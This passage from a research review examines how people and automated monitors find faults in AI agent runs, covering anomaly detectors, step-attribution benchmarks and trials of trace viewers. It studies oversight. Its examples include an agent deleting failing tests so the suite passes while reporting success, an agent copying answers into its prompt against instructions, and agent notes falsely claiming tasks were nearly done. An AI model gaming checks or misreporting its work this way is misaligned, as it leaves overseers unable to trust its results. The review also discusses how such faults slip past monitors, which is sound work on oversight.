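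More detailed measures worked better. Cho and colleagues combined the number of visits to each node, the errors there and how unlikely each transition was, among other features. On one set of customer-service tasks, their program ranked a failed run above a successful one 94% of the time. A simpler monitor for the coding agent SWE-agent raised its alarms about a third of the way through a run, on average. It scored 0.904 on a measure that combines false alarms and missed failures. Because 84.3% of the runs failed, flagging every run would have scored 0.914.

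They also built one map from the customer-service runs of four different language models, and every run fit it perfectly. They take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and instructions shape the map more than the model does. The arrows may therefore hardly change when a developer swaps one model for another, so it is better to compare the counts on them.

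## Finding the anomalous step by eye or with automatic flags

A conformance score sums up a whole run, so a reviewer who wants to know what went wrong still has to find the step where it happened. The reviewer can look for an unusual mark on a chart or have a program flag suspicious steps. Both methods usually detect anomalies, events that differ from what normally happens, so they can turn up harmless steps and miss faults that look normal.

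### Four kinds of anomaly

| Kind | Example in an agent run | Where a reviewer can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare event | One agent in 100 deletes a database | A timeline with one row per event type |
| Unusual order | An agent edits a file before reading it | A variant list or prefix tree |
| Unusual duration | A test suite that normally takes 30 seconds ends after one | A waterfall or timeline in clock time |
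| Wrong content | An edit removes failing tests instead of fixing the bug | The text of the edit |

Whether an action is rare depends on what it is compared with. Nguyen, Turkay and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding User Behaviour through Action Sequences*, worked with security analysts who monitored a login server. One of their examples of suspicious behavior is a user who deletes many accounts but doesn't normally do so, although a colleague might delete accounts every day. Likewise, deleting files is unusual for an agent fixing a bug but routine for one cleaning up a project.

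Run A's edit belongs to the fourth kind. Coding edits by file would make it a rare event if few other agents edit test files, but this works only for faults that people anticipate when they choose the codes. If the subagent had instead written the expected answers directly into the source file, all 40 tests would have passed without a real repair, and a viewer would have coded the change as an ordinary source edit.

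Faults in a step's content are common, so a reviewer who looks only for red bars would miss the cause of most of the failures in *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). The paper labeled the main cause of failure in 170 failed runs. The most common cause, in about 31% of runs, was that an agent misread a tool's output. Malformed tool calls and connection failures, which usually leave an error status, together caused about 5% of the failures, and safety or access rules that blocked the agent caused another 6%.

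### What people find by eye

LifeFlow reports a laboratory study in which ten novices used its prefix tree. After 15 minutes of training, they could quickly answer questions about the data, including some about anomalies. This suggests that beginners can spot an odd branch when asked to look for one.

Reading raw logs takes more knowledge. Layman, Diffo and Zazworka (2014), in *Human Factors in Webserver Log File Analysis*, asked 65 IT professionals and novices to look for malicious activity in excerpts from six web-server logs. Accuracy and time varied significantly with the type of attack, so a single accuracy figure for "finding anomalies" would hide these differences. The more successful participants relied on different log fields from the less successful ones. The choice of fields to display may therefore matter as much as the form of the chart.

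Accuracy can also hide the difference between misses, which are faults the reviewer overlooks, and false alarms, which are normal steps the reviewer marks as faulty. A reviewer who marks every step has no misses but is no help. The experiments on LifeLines2, Outflow, MatrixWave and ShiViz scored answers to set questions, and none counted how many faults people missed without being told what to look for. Only the ShiViz study compared a chart with raw logs.

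### How an autoencoder flags unusual sequences

Guo, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Event Sequences via Sequence Matching and Visual Comparison*, combine an automatic detector with a display that explains its flags. The detector needs no examples of known anomalies, but it assumes that most sequences are normal. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network called a variational autoencoder compresses each sequence into 16 numbers, then tries to rebuild the sequence from them. Training improves the rebuilding, and similar sequences tend to get similar numbers.
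2. The program treats the 16 numbers as a position in space and checks whether a sequence is more isolated than its neighbors. It flags sequences with unusually high isolation scores.
3. For each flagged sequence, the network estimates how likely each type of event was in each period.
4. The program matches the flagged sequence with similar normal ones, event by event. This reveals events that are missing, superfluous or in the wrong period.

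Many other detectors flag sequences that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly. Guo and colleagues use isolation instead because reconstruction focuses on individual events and may miss how the whole sequence unfolds.

In the fourth step, the penalty for an unmatched event depends on its estimated probability *p*. The penalty is 1 − *p* for a superfluous event and *p* for a missing one. Suppose that at some point in a run the network estimates a probability of 0.9 for an edit to the source file and 0.05 for an edit to the test file. In run A, the penalty would then be 0.95 for the test-file edit and 0.9 for the missing source edit, so the program would mark both. The display uses proofreading symbols: a deletion mark for a superfluous event, an insertion mark for a missing one and an arrow for one in the wrong period. A reviewer would see at once that the agent had changed the tests instead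 of the source.

The program would have to flag run A first, though. Even with separate codes for the two kinds of edit, the 20 test-file runs among the 100 invented runs might form their own group, so none would look isolated. The method is better suited to finding one such run among thousands.

Guo and colleagues tested the detector on sequences of operating-system calls from normal and hacked computers. It outperformed two older methods and found more of the anomalies as long as false alarms stayed below 25%. They then applied it to 7,537 heart patients, and it flagged 176.

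Two doctors examined the results in a session of about 90 minutes. They compared one flagged patient with others who had received the same kidney treatment, and the program marked three differences. The doctors agreed that the lack of insulin was abnormal. The regular use of a strong painkiller was rare, but repeated emergencies could explain it. The third difference was a drug they considered reasonable because the patient probably also had liver damage. All three differences were unusual, but only one clearly pointed to a problem with the treatment. The doctors found the system useful and time-saving, but the study didn't measure whether they found more problems with it than without it.

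### How well language models locate the faulty step

Agent developers increasingly ask a language model to read a trace and identify the faulty step. The TRAIL, Who&When and AgentRx benchmarks compare the model's answers with human labels.

TRAIL contains 148 traces from research questions (GAIA) and software tasks (SWE-bench), with 841 labeled errors. Who&When contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents and tests whether a model can identify the earliest step whose correction would have led to success.

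| Benchmark | What counts as correct | Score in 2025 | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL, research questions | Right step and right type of error | 18.3% | 61.6% (May) |
| TRAIL, software tasks | Right step and right type of error | 5.0% | 63.8% (May) |
| Who&When | Exact step | 25.5% and 8.8% on its two parts | 52.7% on both parts combined (October) |

#### TRAIL

The 2026 TRAIL scores come from the company Deepchecks. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges each span separately, then looks for broader problems such as repeated tool calls. When the same model, GPT-5.4, was given each trace whole, it scored only 14.6% on the research questions and 1.4% on the software tasks. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from dividing up the trace rather than a better model.

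These scores are percentages of the errors the system flagged, so they exclude the ones it missed. TRAIL has almost six labeled errors per trace, so a program that correctly flagged only one per trace would score 100% while missing most of the errors.

#### Who&When

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced Who&When, found that models located steps better when they read the record piece by piece. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have a model link steps that depend on each other, then trace how a possible error spread. This resembles searching a provenance graph backward and forward, although the model infers many of the links.

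In one example from Deng and colleagues, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. A browsing agent retrieved the correct table at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in that table, and the count reported at step 19 was five instead of six. Their system correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. This mistake could occur without any step having an error status.

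Their system found the exact step in 48.9% to 52.7% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 14.7% to 17.9% for a single prompt containing the whole trace. But when Deng and colleagues accepted any answer within three steps of the right one, the single prompt scored 60.9% to 72.8%, and their system scored 69.0% to 71.7%. A reviewer who will read the neighboring steps anyway may therefore gain little from the more elaborate system. It is also easier to land within three steps of the right one in a short run, and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the runs in one part of Who&When as relatively short. The same paper found that larger models were not consistently better at identifying the step.

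Models pick the wrong step partly because an error's consequences can be easier to notice than the error itself. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a plausible but wrong tool argument that leads to error messages and repeated attempts. A program that scores each step separately may identify the last attempt as the error. Their method passes some of a later step's suspicion score back to the earlier steps it drew on. With a small open model, it found the exact step in 47.6% of runs in one part of Who&When and 34.5% in the other.

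Artificial errors appear much easier to find. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers injected an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. Deng and colleagues' system located up to 80.3% of the errors in a sample of 300 runs. The single prompt located about 70%, roughly four times its score on Who&When. High scores on injected errors are therefore weak evidence that a program will find naturally occurring ones.

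#### AgentRx and the problem of labels

The AgentRx benchmark consists of 170 failed runs in which Barke and colleagues marked the first failure from which the agent never recovered. Labeling took 20 to 24 minutes per run on average, or 62.5 hours in total. They also built a program of the same name that checks each step against rules derived from the tools, any written policies and the run so far. For example, it might check whether the number of T-shirts an agent reports matches the tool's output. They report that it locates steps 75% better on average than earlier work. In Deng and colleagues' tests on Who&When, the program found the exact step in 35.9% to 39.7% of runs.

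Careful reviewers can disagree about which step to blame. Barke and colleagues found 295 failures in 44 runs of Magentic-One, and agents can recover from some failures. In one run that also belongs to Who&When, the lead agent recovered from the failure originally labeled as the cause, and a later error made the run fail. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) also found runs with several plausible failure points. So some answers marked wrong on these benchmarks may be reasonable. In run A, one reviewer might blame the model call at 66–85, which requested the deletion, and another might blame the edit at 85–86, which carried it out. A flag on either would be equally useful, but only one would count as correct under exact-match scoring.

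A program can also score well on these labels without reading the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents, which usually failed by giving up. The labels put the fault at the point where the agent gave up, so always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs. They could confirm a decisive step by replaying the actions in only 66 of 596 failures. On one part of Who&When, always naming the last step gets about 12%, above the best original score of 8.8%. A benchmark score is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to the score of such a simple rule.

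#### Long coding runs

Scores are lower on long coding runs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found the exact step in 24.4% of runs on software tasks that averaged about 120 steps. *CodeTracer* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 without special tools. Of the steps the model flagged, 16.6% were faulty, and it found 15.8% of all faulty steps. A reviewer who relied on those flags would have missed about five out of six faulty steps, though newer models may do better.

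Who&When and AgentRx contain only failed runs, so they can't be used to measure how often a program flags harmless steps in successful runs. They may also exclude runs like run A, which a simple check would count as a success because its final tests pass. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) presents a benchmark of 1,423 long runs, including 538 correct ones that can be used to measure false alarms.

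### Why most flags can be wrong

False alarms matter because faulty steps are rare. Suppose a run has 200 steps and one of them is faulty. A program flags a faulty step 90% of the time and a normal step 5% of the time. On average, it produces:

- correct flags: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9
- false alarms: 199 × 0.05 = 9.95

Only about 1 in 12 flags is right (0.9/(0.9 + 9.95), or 8.3%). The program can still save time, since the reviewer checks about 11 steps instead of 200. But after a series of false alarms, the reviewer may dismiss the correct flag too.

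Even if the program caught every faulty step, the share of correct flags would rise only to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%, with detection still at 90%, would make almost half of its flags correct.

The share of flags that are correct is far lower if most runs have no faulty step. If only one run in 100 contains one, the program produces about 1,000 false alarms and 0.9 correct flags over the 20,000 steps in those 100 runs, so only about 1 flag in 1,100 is correct.

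The same problem affects programs that flag whole runs. Naagarajan and Streif built one that compares a model's internal activity during a run with its activity in successful runs. At a setting that flags 10% of successful runs, a quarter of the flagged runs are real failures if 5% of all runs fail. If only 1% fail, the share drops to 6%. They recommend using the program to decide which runs people should read first, not to replace human review.

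### Whether flags distract from unflagged steps

Flags can also do harm by making unflagged sessions look safe. The security analysts in Nguyen and colleagues' study normally kept only the sessions with high anomaly scores and examined the highest first. The scores came from an early model whose accuracy nobody had measured systematically, and the analysts warned that the score alone could be misleading. Their filter would have removed any harmful session with a low score before they examined it.

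One of the doctors who used Guo and colleagues' system said he rarely looked at the panel of event probabilities because the symbols already marked the anomalies clearly. A LifeLines2 participant made a similar remark. These comments suggest that marks change where people look, but they don't show how many unmarked faults people miss as a result.

Checking a few unflagged steps at random is an inefficient way to catch missed faults. In the 200-step example, the program leaves about 189 steps unflagged and misses the fault in one run out of ten, so only about 1 unflagged step in 1,900 is faulty. A better test would be to put known faults into some runs, leave them unflagged, and compare how many of them reviewers find with and without flags on other steps. The planted faults should include some that produce no obvious error message, like run A's edit, since an obvious error message may attract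 attention without a flag.

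## How well people review agent runs with these tools

Most trials of trace viewers have tested easier tasks than finding unknown faults. In several trials published in 2026, participants answered questions about what an agent had done, and they usually did better with a new viewer than with logs. In other trials, participants judged whether the agent's work was right. Better displays helped much less with this task, and one may have made people more confident in wrong answers.

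### Finding facts in a trace

| Viewer | People | Compared with | Correct with the new viewer | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeTrace | 20 | Terminal output | 95% | 76% |
| AgentGUI | 8 | The agent's own dashboard | 93% | 80% |
| Graphectory Viewer | 5 | Command-line viewer | 84% | 8% |
| AgentStepper, questions about a run | 12, in two groups | Raw logs | 67% | 64% |
| AgentStepper, finding bugs | 11, in two groups | Raw logs | 60% | 17% |

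#### VibeTrace

Yan and colleagues took ten excerpts from real coding sessions and wrote a multiple-choice question for each about what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. Every participant saw five excerpts in VibeTrace and five as the terminal output of OpenCode, the coding agent that VibeTrace extends. Of the 100 answers given for each format, 5 were wrong with VibeTrace and 24 with the terminal output. Participants took an average of 44.0 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 99.7 seconds with the terminal output.

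VibeTrace colors failed steps red, which helps people find errors that made a step fail. In a separate study with eight experienced users, one participant asked the agent to compare two interface techniques and present the result as a web page. The page never appeared, and the chart showed three red steps. He opened each one and saw that the first, a refused web search, had done no harm. He then read the summary in the last step and learned that the run had failed because the agent had no tool for writing files. Developers whom Yan and colleagues had interviewed before the study distrusted summaries written by agents. This summary was useful, but the user already knew that something had gone wrong. In run A, however, the summary reports success, and the only red step is the first test run.

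#### AgentGUI

Zhao and colleagues used four complete runs of 19 to 40 minutes, in which an agent either trained an image classifier or improved a prompt for answering medical questions. Eight unpaid volunteers answered 14 or 15 questions about one run using AgentGUI and about another using the dashboard that comes with the agent. The questions included how the agent had spent its time, which files it had written and which commands it had run. The quiz also included directions for finding each kind of information.

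With AgentGUI, average time per question fell from 145 seconds to 90. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93%, but a single score of 50% on the dashboard contributed to that gap. The evidence for speed is more consistent. On questions about how the agent had spent its time, the reported p-value of 0.008 is the lowest the test can produce with eight people, so all eight must have been faster with AgentGUI.

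One of the four runs had a fault much like run A's. Against its instructions, the agent had copied the answers to its practice questions into the prompt. It then scored 100% on those questions but 42% on the real test. Zhao and colleagues report accuracy for five types of question, but not how many participants noticed the cheating.

#### Graphectory Viewer

Jyu and colleagues gave five people a set of 25 runs and ten minutes to find five things, such as a run where the agent repeated a command at least 20 times or one with a tool output longer than 20,000 characters. With the command-line viewer of SWE-agent, the participants together got 2 of 25 answers right, and nobody finished in time. With Graphectory Viewer and a second set of runs, they got 21 right, and three people finished early.

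Everyone used the command-line viewer first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The tasks also suited the graph, which draws a repeated command as a loop, while a reader of plain text has to count the repeats. A short program could answer most of these questions without a graph. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge the fixed order and say that the tasks may favor visual search.

#### AgentStepper

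Hutter and Pradel divided twelve students and doctoral candidates into two groups of six. One group read finished runs in AgentStepper, and the other read the raw logs in a code editor. Everyone had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which a coding agent got stuck repeating the same edit. The median scores were practically the same, 67% with AgentStepper and 64% with the raw logs, and individual scores varied widely in both groups.

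Participants then had 12 minutes to find each of two bugs in agent programs, the software that connects a model to its tools. For each bug, three of the five people using AgentStepper found it, compared with one of the six using the logs. Hutter and Pradel excluded one person who already knew both agents. They report both differences as statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with such small numbers. If AgentStepper made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would arise by chance about 20% of the time for each bug. Pooling the two bugs lowers this to about 5%, but that calculation treats two answers from the same person as independent.

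Still, a plausible reason for the advantage is that AgentStepper's users could check saved file versions as well as messages. In one case, a tool returned a success message although its change had never reached the file. The logs contained that message, but the saved versions showed that nothing had changed.

### Judging whether the answer is right

Magentic-UI is Microsoft's interface for an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its trace lists the planned steps and every action, with summaries and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of how well people check this agent's work. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

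#### The existing trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. One task was to work out how much a family would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common fault, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

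These failures reflect the agent's limits as well as the participants' checking, since a person who spots an error may still be unable to get the agent to fix it. Another case was purely a matter of checking. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the order in the browser contained only two of them.

#### Three ways to summarize a run

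The second study tested shorter displays of finished runs. A flowchart showed the main actions. A text explained the answer, with citations linking its statements to screenshots. A checklist showed the requirements the answer had to meet and then the assumptions the agent had made, for instance that the buyer of a museum membership wanted no guest passes. The full trace was always available.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
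|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages of wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 decisions. Each display had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so a single easy task could account for much of the checklist's lead. The checklist also took the longest, and people using it went back to the full trace more often. Some found it hard to follow because it didn't show the order of events. On average, participants liked the checklist best, but those who also ranked the displays by how well they support checking put the long original trace first.

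#### A checklist linked to the trace

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace. Clicking a requirement highlighted the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with an ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong, so someone who accepted every answer would have scored 50%.

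The table gives the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Negative values for time mean people were faster with the new interface.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
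| Time per decision | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | About 0 to 1.88 |

Participants made 37 correct decisions out of 48 with the new interface and 35 with the other. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so both additional correct decisions came from accepting right answers. It's also uncertain whether the new interface helped them find errors faster, because the interval for the difference includes zero.

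Participants could use a web browser, and many did the task themselves to check the agent's answer. This may have reduced the difference in results between the two interfaces. People using an agent for real work would probably put less effort into checking, since they use it to avoid doing the task themselves.

#### Code that passes its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with planted faults. The 36 participants had a task description, a code editor, a place to run their own tests and a coding agent they could question, but no trace viewer. Each person completed six Python tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied checks, and in two it passed the checks but violated a requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions.

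Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. Six Python beginners fixed 17% of their hidden defects, while seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The reviewer of Run A faces a similar problem, because all the remaining tests pass. Run A is probably easier in one respect, since a reviewer who opens the edit can see that three tests are gone, whereas Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had to work out what the code would do.

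After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed. They fixed 28% of hidden defects before this feedback and 51% after it, though practice may have contributed. A visible failure seems to have made people careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Over the whole trial, people did equally well on hidden defects before and after a visible failure.

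### Why the trials seem to disagree

People who are asked a specific question about a trace already know what to look for. If participants in a trial were asked which file the subagent edited in run A, almost anyone with a searchable viewer would find the test file. A reviewer who has only the message "all tests pass" must think of checking the edit, find it, and recognize that the user didn't want the tests deleted.

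Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of reviewers think to check which file changed. If a viewer raises the share of them who read the trace correctly from 76% to 95%, the figures from the VibeTrace trial, then 38% of all reviewers discover the deletion instead of 30%. With a plain log and a reminder that leads 80% of reviewers to check, 61% would discover it.

A checklist can provide such reminders, but its reliability depends on who fills it in. In the Magentic-UI studies, the researchers deliberately marked a requirement as met whenever the trace recorded it as met, even if the trace was wrong, to imitate a system that has only the agent's account. In run A, a checklist would expose the deletion only if someone had required the project to keep all 40 tests and the program counted the tests itself.

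The trace can also lack the evidence reviewers need, however well it is drawn. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies wanted to know which sources the agent hadn't consulted and what it had looked for without success. One said that he could check individual facts but not whether the search had been complete.

#### Going back to the evidence

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a tool that picks out the web pages on which an agent based its answer and opens them live, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. If the agent searched for apartments in the wrong area, the user can see the location on the page, correct it and read the new results.

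In 96 runs that Zhang and colleagues labeled by hand, only 297 of 1,177 steps (25%) contained evidence for the answer. The rest were mostly navigation, dead ends and failed attempts. HANSEL's automatic selection found 86% of the evidence pages, so a reviewer who sees only those pages could miss the one that shows a mistake.

In a trial with 14 people, HANSEL reduced the time and effort needed to check and correct answers. The comparison covers only tasks that participants completed correctly, so it leaves out the cases that matter most for judging a reviewing tool, those in which someone quickly accepted a wrong answer.

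In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) rank the evidence for human reviewers to use in judging 165 web tasks. The state of the website comes first, followed by screenshots, the results of actions and the agent's final answer. The agent's own notes come last, and reviewers can never use them to overrule the other evidence. In some failed runs, the agent wrote in its notes that the task was nearly complete, although it had missed a click or left a form unsaved.

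In each of four test settings, the reviewers found 9 to 14 successful runs that an automatic checker had marked as failures. But they examined only runs marked as failures, so their review could raise the success rate but not lower it.

### Confidence in wrong answers

A reviewer who feels unsure can ask a colleague or look again, so doubt is useful if it tends to accompany mistakes. In the third Magentic-UI study, this was true only of the ordinary trace:

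| Decision | Average confidence with the ordinary trace | Average confidence with the new interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the ordinary trace, participants were clearly less confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, but with the new interface this difference disappeared. The second row is based on only 11 decisions per interface, so this could partly be chance. If the result is real, participants using the new interface still accepted wrong answers but no longer had lower confidence as a warning sign.

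Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the green check marks may have contributed to misplaced trust. They also found a more general reason, which is that participants in the second study who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Participants caught the smallest share of errors with the flowchart, which emphasizes the process most. An agent can execute a step of a sensible plan badly, and a summary of the plan leaves out the details that would reveal the mistake.

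Judged by its process alone, run A looks just as trustworthy as run B.

Other participants trusted an answer because the display showed evidence for it, even when they hadn't looked at all the screenshots. In the third study, people often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. A total can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct, for example if the agent made up one of the prices.

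Dissanayake and colleagues found the same overconfidence without any summary display. Participants failed to fix 43 hidden defects for which they gave a confidence rating, and in 34 of these cases (79%) the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5. After seeing their first results, participants fixed more defects, but their average confidence on these tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one of their two hidden defects and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the defect they fixed. People used the scale differently, so the ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks. A viewer could ask reviewers how carefully they checked each run and suggest a second look when a rating is unusually low for that person.

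Counting clicks would be a poor way to measure how carefully people review. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 43% on tasks where they missed it, and they may have been reading or thinking in those pauses. Typing speed and cursor distance were unrelated to whether they fixed the defect. Eye movements and heart rate were not reliable signs of careful checking either. Time on the task was a better sign, at 10.8 minutes for fixed defects and 5.8 for missed ones, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

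### How much the trials can show

All these samples are small, and few of the participants resemble the people whose job will be to review agents. Hutter and Pradel's participants were students and doctoral candidates, most with little or no experience with agents. The participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies all had experience with agents, but eight of the twelve in the second study had already taken part in the first.

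The third Magentic-UI study was too small to detect even a considerable improvement. Its participants caught 54% of wrong answers with the ordinary trace. A trial would need about 80 decisions on wrong answers with each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%, even if every decision came from a different person. This study had 24, so the new interface may still help people catch errors. The AgentStepper trial's results are compatible with the viewer making no difference to finding bugs.

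Most of the trials also compared the new viewer with a weak alternative, such as terminal output or raw logs. Many developers use these, but a company that reviews agents regularly is more likely to have a trace viewer with search and a waterfall. AgentGUI was tested against a stronger alternative, a graphical dashboard with the same information, and its accuracy gain was smaller than VibeTrace's or Graphectory Viewer's. None of the trials compared two of the standard layouts, such as a waterfall and a sequence chart, on the same runs.

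The traces were also short. Yan and colleagues used excerpts, and the longest run in the AgentGUI trial lasted 40 minutes, far less than the runs behind Anthropic's break-ins. A viewer may be more useful on a run too long to read in full, but a longer run also has more places where a reviewer can miss a fault.

The people who built VibeTrace, AgentGUI, Graphectory Viewer, AgentStepper and HANSEL tested their own tools and chose the tasks. The Magentic-UI researchers also tested their own design, but they reported that it barely improved accuracy and raised confidence in wrong answers, so bias in its favor is unlikely to explain their result. They prepared the summaries and highlights by hand, and an automatic version would make its own mistakes and might perform worse. Dissanayake and colleagues ran the largest of these trials and had no viewer to promote, but because they didn't test one,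 their trial can't show whether a viewer would have helped.

#### Ratings without a test

The only evidence for some tools is their users' opinions. Five researchers tried TraceView and gave a median rating of 5 out of 5 to the statement that it is more efficient than raw logs, but Sajadi and colleagues did not time them. Their ratings of whether they could interpret the graph without guessing ranged from 1 to 5. Gao and colleagues also relied on experts' ratings to compare Graph of Trace favorably with raw logs. Users of AGDebugger gave its reset function 4.9 out of 5, but only two of eight steered the agents to the right answer within half an hour.

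In the AgentStepper trial, people who answered questions about a run with AgentStepper felt significantly more successful than people who used the logs, although the median scores were only three percentage points apart. Across all three tasks, average frustration was 2.4 out of 7 with AgentStepper and 5.4 with the logs. A less frustrating tool is worth having, and people may be more willing to review runs with it, but their satisfaction doesn't show that they find more faults in those runs.
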